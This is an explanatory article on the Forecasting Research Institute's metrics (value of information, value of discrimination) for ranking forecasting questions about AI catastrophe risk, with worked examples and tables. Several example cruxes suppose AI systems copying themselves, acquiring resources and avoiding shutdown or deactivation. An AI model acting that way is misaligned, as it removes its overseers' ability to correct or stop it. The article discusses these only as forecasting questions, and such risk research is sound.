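# Ranking forecasting questions by value of information: the Forecasting Research Institute's metrics for AI risk

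## What the metrics are for, and what to ask the forecasters

In forecasting research, the value of information (VOI) of a question measures how much a person expects its answer to change their forecast of something else, usually an outcome too distant to wait for. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that runs forecasting tournaments and studies how to make forecasts useful to policymakers, developed a set of these measures in two studies published in 2024 and applied them to the risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) before 2100. The measures rank questions by how much their answers should change a forecaster's estimate of that risk, so a question can be interesting in itself and still rank low.

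*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) observes that forecasting researchers have put most of their effort into finding accurate forecasters and improving their accuracy, and comparatively little into choosing what to ask them. Public forecasting platforms do not solve this problem, because their users pick the questions they like, which tend to be ones people care about for their own sake, such as who will win an election.

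FRI met the problem in its own Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part. Some were experts on particular threats to humanity, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the groups disagreed most about AI, and that few people changed their minds even though participants could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to reconcile with the idea that participants were weighing evidence carefully.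 They suspect that people looked for confirmation of what they already believed, because nobody could check a forecast for 2100 any time soon.

The tournament also included dozens of shorter-run questions, but these did little to explain the gap. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two groups often agreed about near-term AI developments but still disagreed about extinction. Experts had commented fairly loosely on the draft questions, but nobody had worked out which ones were most relevant to the long-run risk.

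### Cruxes, conditional trees and red flags

FRI's method starts from an ultimate question, written U. In the conditional trees study, U was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. This meant the world population falling below 5,000 at any time before that date, with AI as a proximate cause. A crux question, written c, is a nearer-term yes/no question whose answer would change someone's forecast of U. P(U) and P(c) are the forecaster's probabilities for the two events. P(U|c) is a conditional forecast, the probability the forecaster would give U if they learned that c had happened.

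A conditional tree arranges several cruxes in time order and shows how each one changes the probability of the final outcome. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with invented numbers about infection. Learning that someone has been vaccinated halves the probability that they will catch the disease, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. A starting probability of 10% would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%. The tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram showing which events change the probabilities of which others. Interviewees needed about ten minutes to learn the method.

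The links in a tree need not be causal. Suppose a government passes strict AI regulations. The rules might make a catastrophe less likely, but a forecaster who hears of them could reasonably become more worried, because something alarming may have prompted them. Rosenberg and colleagues judged from the written reasoning that most participants treated the event as evidence about the state of the world. So a P(U|c) above P(U) does not mean the forecaster thinks c itself does harm.

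VOI is the average size of the change in a forecaster's belief about U across the two possible answers to c, weighted by the probability the forecaster gives each answer. The weighting matters because people arguing about AI often use "crux" for any event that would transform their opinion, however unlikely the event. FRI calls those events red flags and treats them separately.

A red flag from FRI's adversarial collaboration, a separate study in which AI skeptics and people concerned about AI worked together on their disagreement, shows the difference. The red flag, "escalating warning shots", was two AI-caused disasters by 2030 with large and increasing death tolls. The skeptics' median forecast for this was 0.25%. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe started at 0.1%. It would rise to 1.3%, thirteen times as high, if the disasters happened, and stay at 0.1% if they didn't. A skeptic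 with those forecasts would therefore see a 399 in 400 chance of learning almost nothing from the question by the end of 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues use the example of a made-up forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI systems will show an ability to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. If they do, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Both changes are modest, but she is certain to make one of them, and both answers are plausible. Her question would score about as well as the highly ranked cruxes of the study participants most concerned about AI.

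### From interviews to thirteen questions

To find good cruxes, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters who think about AI risk. They found the experts through recommendations from FRI's funder and their own networks. They had hoped for a range of views on how soon powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, but 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%, so the team added superforecasters with lower estimates. This skew matters less than it would in a poll, because the aim was to collect good questions and not to measure expert opinion, though it must have shaped which questions came up.

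Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer explained the tree, mentioned a $1,000 prize for anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions, and asked for P(U). The published script warns interviewers not to accept a conditional answer at this point. People often say that disaster is very probable *if we do nothing*, which is not a forecast of what will happen.

Next, the interviewee looked for cruxes by brainstorming events that could happen by a given date and would most raise their estimate of the probability of extinction. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. They chose the best one, or joined two with an "and" or an "or", added detail, and said what their estimate would be if it came true. Then they did the same for a second date and usually a third. The dates were initially 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these didn't suit people who expected powerful AI within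 a few years, so the interviewers began letting people pick their own. If someone's estimate was already very high, the interviewers might ask for events that would lower it.

The 10% floor was meant to keep out red flags, but it only partly worked, because interviewees still leaned towards dramatic, improbable events. McCaslin and colleagues later wondered whether the floor should have been higher, for two reasons. Experts on a danger may think its warning signs are more likely than superforecasters do. People may also anchor on 10% and never consider more likely events, which many of the informative questions could be about.

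Interviewees seldom phrase their concerns as questions that anyone could settle later. One expert's crux was the development of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a phrase from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. FRI's question writers turned this into a question about whether Carlsmith would say, by 2030, that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed. A panel of experts would decide if he was unavailable. For each crux, the writers drafted several versions and looked for ways a question might resolve "yes" without the feared event, or "no" despite it. They also changed thresholds and dropped conditions that made one answer nearly certain, since such questions have hardly any VOI. They ended up with 75 questions, many of them overlapping.

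Rating a question carefully takes about 20 minutes, so rating all 75 would have taken each forecaster 25 hours. FRI first screened the set with what it calls short-fuse forecasts, in which eight superforecasters gave P(c) and P(U|c) for each question after about a minute's thought. It wanted questions that had scored well with superforecasters, questions likely to matter to experts, and questions on which the two groups might move closer to agreement, plus a couple drawn at random from the low scorers to check the screening. Thirteen questions went forward, eleven from the interviews and two popular ones from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

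FRI initially screened out a question about whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would then fail to respond effectively. FRI later included it and one other rejected question in a supplementary survey, where it got the highest average score the superforecasters gave to any question. Nearly all of that average came from a single respondent. FRI probably rejected the question at first because the screen ranked the superforecasters' answers by their median, which one very high score barely affects.

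### Who answered, and what they had to supply

The same eight superforecasters took the main survey, and seven or eight of them answered each question. All put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and all had already spent weeks debating the subject in the adversarial collaboration. Eleven experts also took part. All of them put the risk above 1%, and all but one put it at 5% or more. The experts had less time, so each chose a version with three or six questions drawn at random from the thirteen, and only four to six experts rated any one question. When a reader asked why experts seemed so sure that a certain warning sign would mean higher risk, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the sample was too small to read much into any one figure.

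A respondent had to supply P(U) once, then P(c) and P(U|c) for each question. The survey did not need to ask for the probability of U if the crux fails to happen, because it follows from the other three. A forecaster's present belief has to equal the average of the two beliefs they might come to hold, weighted by the chance of each:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + (1 − P(c)) × P(U|not-c)

Rearranged, this gives:

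P(U|not-c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] ÷ (1 − P(c))

For Alice, that is (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%.

The arithmetic can also show that a forecaster's answers are inconsistent. For example, a forecaster might say that extinction has a 1% chance, that a crux has a 30% chance, and that extinction would have a 5% chance if the crux came true. The chance of both the crux and extinction happening is then 30% of 5%, or 1.5%, which is more than the 1% the forecaster gave to extinction overall. With those figures, the formula gives an impossible P(U|not-c) of about minus 0.7%. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, which is rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone.

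FRI's survey checked that P(U) exceeded P(c) × P(U|c) in every answer. When an answer broke this rule, the survey prompted the respondent to revise it, and if the answers were still inconsistent at the end, the researchers followed up in person. McCaslin and colleagues say that respondents often struggled at first to give consistent answers, and that the research team finds such questions hard too.

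The check doesn't identify which of the three numbers is wrong. The forecaster above could pass it either by raising P(U) to 2% or by cutting P(U|c) to 2%. The crux would multiply the risk by 2.5 after the first change and by 2 after the second, so the score can depend on which number the forecaster changes.

The rule is most restrictive for people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to news that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues offer this as one reason why no question about the years to 2030 could be expected to change the skeptics' estimates much.

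### The stand-ins who guessed wrong

Experts were too busy to screen 75 questions, so FRI had five teammates and collaborators who had spent a lot of time with concerned experts try to answer as those experts would. They ranked their top ten questions for each of three periods and gave quick forecasts only for those.

The superforecasters' ratings of the 2030 questions had a strong negative correlation with the scores calculated from the experts' own answers, so the questions they favoured tended to be the ones the experts learned least from. The clearest case is EX30, which asked whether AI systems would be buying goods and services for companies on a large scale without human involvement. It was drawn at random from the bottom half, only to confirm that the screen had rejected the right questions. The superforecasters ranked it last among the 2030 questions, while the experts ranked it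 second of seven.

Only four experts rated EX30, so luck could explain much of its result. The other random draw, about failing institutions and falling charitable giving, came last among the experts' later-dated questions, as the screen implied. The stand-ins also did moderately well on questions about 2050 and 2070. Still, McCaslin and colleagues conclude that many of the 2030 questions they discarded might have scored higher than the ones they kept if these experts had seen them, so the thirteen can't be treated as the experts' own shortlist.

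### Doing it for less

The procedure took a great deal of work. Experts were happy to be interviewed but less keen to rate questions afterwards, which is slow for people who don't forecast regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute recommends the full procedure only for especially important topics with a large research budget. For other projects, it suggests using fewer cruxes per tree and writing up only one or two questions per interview. Language models, or a crowd working for prizes, might take over some of the question writing or screening.

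Dropping the third date would shorten each interview by 10 to 15 minutes. The team also regretted not asking for P(c) in the interviews. An interviewer who has P(c) and P(U|c) for several candidate events can roughly estimate each event's VOI during the interview and help the interviewee choose the best one, before anyone spends hours turning a less useful event into a question.

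## Calculating how much a question would tell one forecaster

A forecaster supplies three numbers, P(U), P(c) and P(U|c). These are enough to calculate VOI, since P(U|not-c) follows from them. Alice, the made-up forecaster, has a 35% chance of moving from 20% to 28% and a 65% chance of moving to 15.7%. Combining these two possible changes into a single score requires a measure of how far each later belief is from her present one.

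### The distance between two beliefs

FRI measures the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes/no event, with the old and new probabilities written as "old" and "new", it is:

KL(new || old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log[(1 − new) ÷ (1 − old)]

VOI is then:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) || P(U)) + [1 − P(c)] × KL(P(U|not-c) || P(U))

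The KL divergence can be read as an average gain in log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The score is always zero or below, and closer to zero is better. Suppose Alice learns that c has happened and moves from 20% to 28% on the ultimate question. If 28% is the right probability, then 28% of the time the event happens and her score is log(0.28 ÷ 0.20) higher than if she had stayed at 20%. The other 72% of the time it doesn't happen, and her score is log(0.80 ÷ 0.72) lower. Her average gain is the KL divergence. VOI is therefore the improvement in log score on the ultimate question that a forecaster expects from learning the answer to c, as Rosenberg and colleagues describe it. The expectation uses the forecaster's own probabilities, so a badly calibrated forecaster may gain much less than the VOI implies.

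With base-2 logarithms, VOI is measured in bits. A "yes" is worth 0.0265 bits to Alice and a "no" 0.0089 bits, so her VOI is 0.35 × 0.0265 + 0.65 × 0.0089, or 0.0150 bits. Rosenberg and colleagues give 0.0045 for the same forecasts, which matches the result with base-10 logarithms, where every score is about 3.3 times smaller. Raw VOI figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if they use the same base.

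A question scores zero if neither answer would change the forecaster's mind, however likely or newsworthy the event is. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code for the adversarial collaboration, a skeptic with the alias Eve put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%. Her crux was whether AI would be involved in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 and a cybersecurity breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. She gave this a 15% chance, but her estimate of the risk would have stayed at 3% if it happened. Her P(U|not-c) is then also 3%, so both KL terms and the VOI are zero.

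### Percent of maximum

Raw VOI is hard to interpret, and it has a ceiling that depends on how certain the forecaster already is. That ceiling is the entropy of P(U), a measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50%, and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. To see why it is the maximum, suppose Alice could ask an infallible oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. By her own lights she has a 20% chance of moving to 100% and an 80% chance of moving to 0%. The average KL divergence over those two answers is exactly H(20%), or 0.722 bits, and no question can tell her more about U than the answer to U itself. Dividing by this ceiling gives the percent of maximum, or POM:

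POM VOI = VOI ÷ H(P(U))

Alice's question scores 0.0150 ÷ 0.722, or 2.1%. The base of the logarithm cancels out. Alice can expect the answer to remove 2.1% of her uncertainty about U.

The maximum VOI is very low for forecasters who are nearly certain. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a forecaster, Adeeb, who puts the risk at one in a million. An infallible oracle would give him only about 0.00002 bits, roughly 1/700 of what Alice expects from her fairly ordinary crux. If FRI ranked questions by raw VOI, forecasters like Adeeb would hardly affect the ranking.

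Rosenberg and colleagues offer two illustrations of what a good score looks like. They chose the numbers to match the median participant's best question in each camp, 5.29% for the concerned and 9.53% for the skeptics. The formulas give nearly the same results:

| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptical forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of U | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of the crux | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of U if the crux happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
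| Probability of U if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| VOI | 0.042 bits | 0.0077 bits |
| Entropy of the starting belief | 0.811 bits | 0.081 bits |
| POM VOI | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The skeptic expects to learn less than a fifth as many bits as the concerned forecaster, but those bits are almost twice as large a share of the skeptic's uncertainty. Normalising therefore reverses which forecaster has the higher score, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out what would change each person's mind. It also means that a high percentage can represent very little information.

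The normalisation matters more than FRI's explanation of its method implies. Because many of their forecasters were working with very low probabilities, Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure. They think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. KL divergence alone ranks these two changes the other way, scoring the first at 0.0006 bits and the second at 0.0048. Dividing each score by the entropy of the starting forecast gives the intended order, at 4.9% and 0.8%.

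### A one-in-200 event that scores 25%

One respondent in the conditional trees study shows how strongly the measure can reward an unlikely event. This is the superforecaster responsible for nearly all of the top-ranked question's average. The forecasts were a P(U) of 0.1%, a P(c) of 0.5% and a P(U|c) of 10%. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The risk if the crux doesn't happen is (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.10) ÷ 0.995, or 0.0503%.
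2. A "yes" moves the forecaster from 0.1% to 10%, a KL divergence of 0.529 bits.
3. A "no" moves them from 0.1% to 0.0503%, a KL divergence of 0.00022 bits.
4. VOI is 0.005 × 0.529 + 0.995 × 0.00022, or 0.00286 bits.
5. The entropy of a 0.1% belief is 0.0114 bits, so POM VOI is 0.00286 ÷ 0.0114, or 25%.

That is a very high score for something the respondent is 99.5% sure won't happen. The red flag described earlier, a pair of escalating AI disasters, was also very unlikely (0.25%) and would also greatly raise the forecast of catastrophe (from 0.1% to 1.3%), but a skeptic with those forecasts gets a POM VOI of only 0.7%. The scores differ because the two events account for different shares of the total risk. For the superforecaster, the chance of both the crux and the catastrophe is 0.5% of 10%, or 0.05%, which is half of all the risk they see. For the skeptic, the chance of both the escalating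 disasters and the catastrophe is only about 3% of the total risk. An unlikely crux can score well if the forecaster thinks it would probably be part of how any catastrophe happened.

The score is also sensitive to small changes in the forecaster's answers. If the same person had answered 5% instead of 10% for P(U|c), POM VOI would have changed by a factor of two and a half, to about 10%. Probably no one can reliably tell 5% from 10% when imagining the aftermath of a one-in-200 event.

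A hypothetical forecaster also starts at 0.1% but gives their crux a 50% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would double their estimate to 0.2%, and a "no" would reduce it to zero.

| | Superforecaster's crux | Invented crux |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the crux | 0.5% | 50% |
| Probability of U if the crux happens | 10% | 0.2% |
| Probability of U if it does not | 0.05% | 0% |
| Expected absolute change | 0.099 percentage points | 0.100 percentage points |
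| Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | 111 | 2 |
| POM VOI | 25% | 9% |

The expected absolute change is how many percentage points the forecaster's estimate would move on average. The invented crux scores very slightly higher than the other question on that measure but barely a third as much on POM VOI, so the two measures rank the questions in opposite orders.

The zero in the table would have been a problem in practice, because Rosenberg and colleagues excluded seven sets of forecasts that implied a P(U|not-c) of exactly 0% or 100%. They considered such certainty implausible and probably a mistake. The comparison doesn't depend on the zero, though. If the invented forecaster's P(U|c) were 0.1995%, their P(U|not-c) would be slightly above zero, and they would still have the larger absolute change and a POM VOI of about 9%.

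### Other ways to score a question

Researchers have proposed several measures of a question's usefulness. These measures can rank the same questions differently, as Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CruxBench*, a benchmark that scores forecasting questions written by AI models.

Expected absolute change is the easiest metric to explain, and it suits some purposes better than VOI. If the harm from a catastrophe is fixed, expected harm rises in direct proportion to its probability, so a percentage point matters equally anywhere on the scale. VOI gives more weight to movements near 0% and 100%. Someone who goes from 0.1% to 10% has changed their view of the world much more than someone who goes from 40% to 49.9%, although both have moved 9.9 points. FRI has a good reason to prefer VOI because it was studying why people hold the beliefs they do. A funder comparing the expected harm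 from different risks might reasonably choose absolute change.

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the crux if U happens, divided by its probability if U doesn't. A "yes" on the crux multiplies the odds of U by this ratio. Dai and colleagues report that FRI researchers objected, in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, December 2025), that likelihood ratios ignore the probability that the crux will happen.

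If a forecaster starts at 10% and would go to 50% after a "yes", the likelihood ratio is 9 however likely that "yes" is. POM VOI is 19% if the chance of a "yes" is 10%, but less than 0.2% if the chance is one in a thousand. A likelihood ratio is still useful to someone looking for warning signs, since it shows how strong the evidence would be if it came, but it doesn't show whether the question is worth asking when there is only time for a few.

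Entropy reduction looks like a different measure again: it is the forecaster's uncertainty before the answer minus their uncertainty after it. Averaged over both answers, it equals VOI. The KL divergence can be written as the expected log score of the new belief minus the expected log score of keeping the old one. The expected score of keeping the old belief depends on the new probability in a straight line, so its average over the two answers is its value at the average new belief. For a consistent forecaster that average is P(U), which leaves:

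VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U|c)) + (1 − P(c)) × H(P(U|not-c))]

This equality doesn't hold for one answer taken alone. McCaslin and colleagues state in a footnote that the KL divergence for a "yes" is equivalent to the reduction in entropy after a "yes", which is wrong. The concerned forecaster who starts at 25% is a counterexample:

| | KL divergence | Entropy reduction |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (25% to 6.2%, probability 20%) | 0.178 bits | 0.476 bits |
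| "No" (25% to 29.7%, probability 80%) | 0.008 bits | −0.066 bits |
| Weighted average | 0.042 bits | 0.042 bits |

A "no" moves this forecaster closer to 50%, making them less certain, so the entropy reduction is negative. The KL divergence is still positive because the belief has moved. The slip doesn't affect FRI's scores, which average over both answers, but it affects how to read them. A POM VOI of 25% doesn't mean the answer will leave the forecaster 25% less uncertain. If the superforecaster's one-in-200 event happened, the entropy of their belief would rise about 41-fold, from 0.011 to 0.469 bits. Entropy is expected to fall only because a "no" would cut it nearly in half.

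The distinction matters in practice when only one answer is available. Dai and colleagues take beliefs from prediction market prices shortly before and after a crux resolves, so they never see how the price would have moved after the opposite answer. They show that KL divergence and entropy reduction estimate the same VOI when averaged over many questions, though the two measures can differ considerably in a limited sample. They use KL divergence mainly because it is never negative and varies less from question to question when the updates are small or moderate. They caution that the KL divergence observed for one crux is not that crux's VOI.

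### Value of information in decision analysis

"Value of information" has an older meaning in decision analysis, where it is the expected gain from using the information to make a better decision. Information is worth nothing by this definition to someone who would do the same thing whatever they learned. Dai and colleagues cite work from the 1960s by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, and by Ronald Howard.

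Suppose Alice could buy a safeguard that would certainly prevent a catastrophe causing a loss of 100 units. At her present 20%, her expected loss without it is 20 units. If the safeguard costs 10, she should buy it now and after either answer to her crux, because even a "no" leaves an expected loss of 15.7, so the answer has no decision value. If the safeguard costs 18, she should still buy it now, but after a "no" she would be 2.3 units better off accepting the expected loss of 15.7. A "no" has a 65% chance, so knowing the answer before she decides is worth 1.5 units. Her FRI score is 2.1% of the maximum in both cases.

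The two meanings coincide in one special case, when the decision is which probability to report and the reward is the log score. The expected gain from a better decision is then exactly the expected KL divergence. For any other decision, someone has to specify the options and how bad each outcome would be. FRI's measure doesn't require this, so people who face different choices or disagree about what is at stake can use it to compare questions.

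## Calculating whether a question would narrow a disagreement

VOI measures how much one person expects to learn. Two people could both learn a lot from the same answer and still end up further apart, so FRI has a second score for disagreements, the value of discrimination (VOD). It measures how much two forecasters' disagreement about U should shrink, on average, once they know the answer to a crux question. A crux with a positive VOD is called convergent, and one with a negative VOD is called divergent. McCaslin and colleagues gave two of the thirteen places on their shortlist to the questions with the highest VOD in the screening round.

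### From two sets of forecasts to one score

VOD needs the same forecasts as VOI, but from two people. The calculation starts with how far apart their two values of P(U) are now. KL divergence gives a different result depending on which belief comes first, so FRI adds the two directions together. As Rosenberg and colleagues explain it, one part is what the first forecaster would gain in log score by adopting the second's view, if the second is right. The other part is the same thing in reverse. For two beliefs a and b about a yes/no event, the sum simplifies to:

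D(a, b) = (a − b) × [log(a ÷ (1 − a)) − log(b ÷ (1 − b))]

The initial disagreement is the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds. The same formula gives the disagreement after a "yes", using the two values of P(U|c), and after a "no", using the two values of P(U|not-c).

Averaging these two results requires a single P(c), but the forecasters may have given very different ones. FRI uses the geometric mean of their odds: multiply the two odds together, take the square root, and convert the result back into a probability. With this method the compromise chances of a "yes" and a "no" add up to 100%, which they wouldn't if FRI took the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves. Writing the compromise as P\*(c):

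VOD = D(now) − [P\*(c) × D(after yes) + (1 − P\*(c)) × D(after no)]

POM VOD = VOD ÷ D(now)

A POM VOD of 100% means the two people will agree completely whatever the answer is. The value can fall below −100%, because a disagreement can more than double.

Suppose Nina puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and Oscar puts it at 1%. Nina thinks a crux has a 60% chance of happening and would raise her estimate of the risk to 30% if it did. Oscar gives the crux a 10% chance and would raise his estimate to 5.5%.

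| | Nina | Oscar | Gap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 points | 0.880 bits |
| If the crux happens | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 points | 0.706 bits |
| If it does not | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 points | 0.152 bits |

Their odds on the crux are 1.5 and 0.111. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.408, which corresponds to a probability of 29%. The expected disagreement is 0.29 × 0.706 + 0.71 × 0.152, or 0.313 bits. VOD is therefore 0.567 bits, and POM VOD is 64%.

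The 64% refers to disagreement measured in bits. In percentage points, the expected gap falls by 46%, from 19 points to about 10. A "yes" would widen the gap in points but still reduce the disagreement in bits, because Oscar's odds would rise by a much larger factor than Nina's.

### Why people who agree about the crux can't expect to converge

Each of the two illustrative forecasters, with POM VOI scores of 5.2% and 9.5%, has a good question by FRI's standards. If these were the same question, it would be a bad one for settling their disagreement. Both forecasters give the crux a 20% chance, so the compromise probability is also 20%.

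| | Concerned | Skeptical | Gap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 points | 1.21 bits |
| If the crux happens | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.8 points | 0.03 bits |
| If it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.3 points | 1.96 bits |

A "yes" would nearly end the disagreement, but a "no" is four times as likely and would increase it. The expected disagreement is 1.57 bits, and POM VOD is −30%. The expected gap is still 24 points.

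No choice of numbers could have made this score positive. If two consistent forecasters share the same P(c), their present beliefs are both averages of their possible later ones, with the same weights. KL divergence is jointly convex, which means that the divergence between two such averages is never greater than the average of the separate divergences:

D(now) ≤ P(c) × D(after yes) + (1 − P(c)) × D(after no)

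The right-hand side is the expected disagreement after the answer, so VOD must be zero or negative. Two people may disagree strongly about what a "yes" would mean and about what a "no" would mean, but some of that disagreement cancels out until they know the answer.

A convergent crux therefore has to be an event to which the two people assign different probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues give an extreme example in which one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and the other at 40%. The first person sees a 1% chance that AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030, and the second sees a 44% chance. Both would put the risk of extinction at 90% if that growth happened and below 1% if it didn't. The POM VOD is 99.3% because nearly all of their disagreement about extinction comes from their disagreement about growth.

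Elsewhere in the same report, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when two people disagree a lot, probably no single question would settle much of their disagreement, since otherwise they would already disagree less. That follows if the two people agree about P(c), but an example in the report shows that it doesn't follow in general.

### Eight weeks of argument

FRI tested VOD in its adversarial collaboration, which ran from April to May 2023. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the earlier tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. The ultimate question was broader than in the conditional trees study, covering both extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that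 the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other camp to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts. They then developed four questions more carefully, some of them new versions of the quick ones, with about an hour for each forecast.

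The debate changed few minds. The skeptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring, not to anything the skeptics had said. In a final survey, each camp could summarise the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the estimates moved so little.

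### The best convergent crux

The question that narrowed the disagreement between the camps most was whether ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The median concerned participant gave such a finding a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%.

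Rosenberg and colleagues calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The evaluator question, in its quick or its longer version, was the most convergent crux for 49 of them. The next best question came first for only seven. The median pair by POM VOD on the longer version were participants with the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
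|---|---|---|
| Probability of U | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Probability of the crux | 15% | 31.5% |
| Probability of U if the crux happens | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Probability of U if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The compromise P(c) is 22.2%, and POM VOD is 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the pair's gap would narrow from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. They seem to have taken 5.35% off the gap in points, although the percentage applies to disagreement measured by KL divergence. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, so the best crux in the study would narrow the gap by about one point.

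Even that result depends on using the compromise probability of a "yes". Blake's estimate would hardly change after either answer, so any convergence has to come from Yael's estimate falling, and Yael can't consistently expect that. The expected disagreement rises by 0.2% if it is calculated with Yael's 31.5% instead of the compromise, and falls by 9.6% with Blake's 15%. The question can therefore be expected to narrow their disagreement only to the extent that Yael overestimates the chance of a "yes".

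The same thing happens on a larger scale with another pair, Flint and Riley, for whom the question has a POM VOD of 23%. The score is high because Flint, a skeptic, gives a "yes" a 1% chance and Riley gives it 55%. A "yes" would raise Flint's estimate from 1.1% to only 1.3%. If the evaluators find nothing, Riley's estimate will fall from 30% to about 24%. Neither pair converges on a midpoint between their estimates.

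These scores also depend on probabilities people gave in spring 2023, soon after GPT-4's release. Anyone using the question now would need to collect new forecasts.

### What united and divided the camps

The table gives median scores for a selection of questions. All of them resolve by 2030 except the one on economic growth.

| Question | POM VOI, concerned | POM VOI, skeptics | POM VOD |
|---|---|---|---|
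| Evaluator finds dangerous autonomous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| AI robot can assemble a complex model car | 0.46% | 0.00% | 2.81% |
| Major powers at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Computing needed for a top AI result falls 100-fold in a month | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.43% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.00% |
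| Theoretical solution to AI alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |
| US adopts at least four of twelve proposed AI policies | 0.40% | 0.01% | −7.10% |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |

Each camp usually learned very little from the questions the other found most informative. The concerned participants learned most from questions about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics, who doubted that anything could kill everyone quickly, learned more from questions about lethal technology. The evaluator question is a partial exception. Rosenberg and colleagues sort by raw VOI, which places it only eighth for the skeptics, but it ranks second for that group by POM VOI.

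Whether a question would narrow or widen the disagreement depended largely on whether a "no" would reassure or worry the concerned participants. On most of these questions, the skeptics would barely change their views, and they usually thought the event less likely than the concerned participants did. The compromise P(c) was therefore lower than the concerned participants' own estimate, which gave extra weight to a "no". The absence of a major war would reassure the concerned participants, so that question was convergent. They would be more worried if the proposed AI policies did not come about. The median concerned participant gave those policies a 65% chance and the median skeptic 15%, and the question was strongly divergent.

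The most divergent question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. The median pair were Riley and Claire, a skeptic. Riley would go from 30% to 15% after a "yes" and to 33.8% after a "no", while Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%. POM VOD was −10.33% using a compromise probability of 4.8%, but would have been −0.3% using Riley's 20%. Riley expects no change on average, but a skeptic who thinks the researchers won't change their minds should expect Riley to grow more worried.

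Participants disagreed, within the camps as well as between them, about what economic growth above 15% would imply for the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought the risk would be higher, eight thought it would be lower, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very capable AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

### How far to trust the ordering

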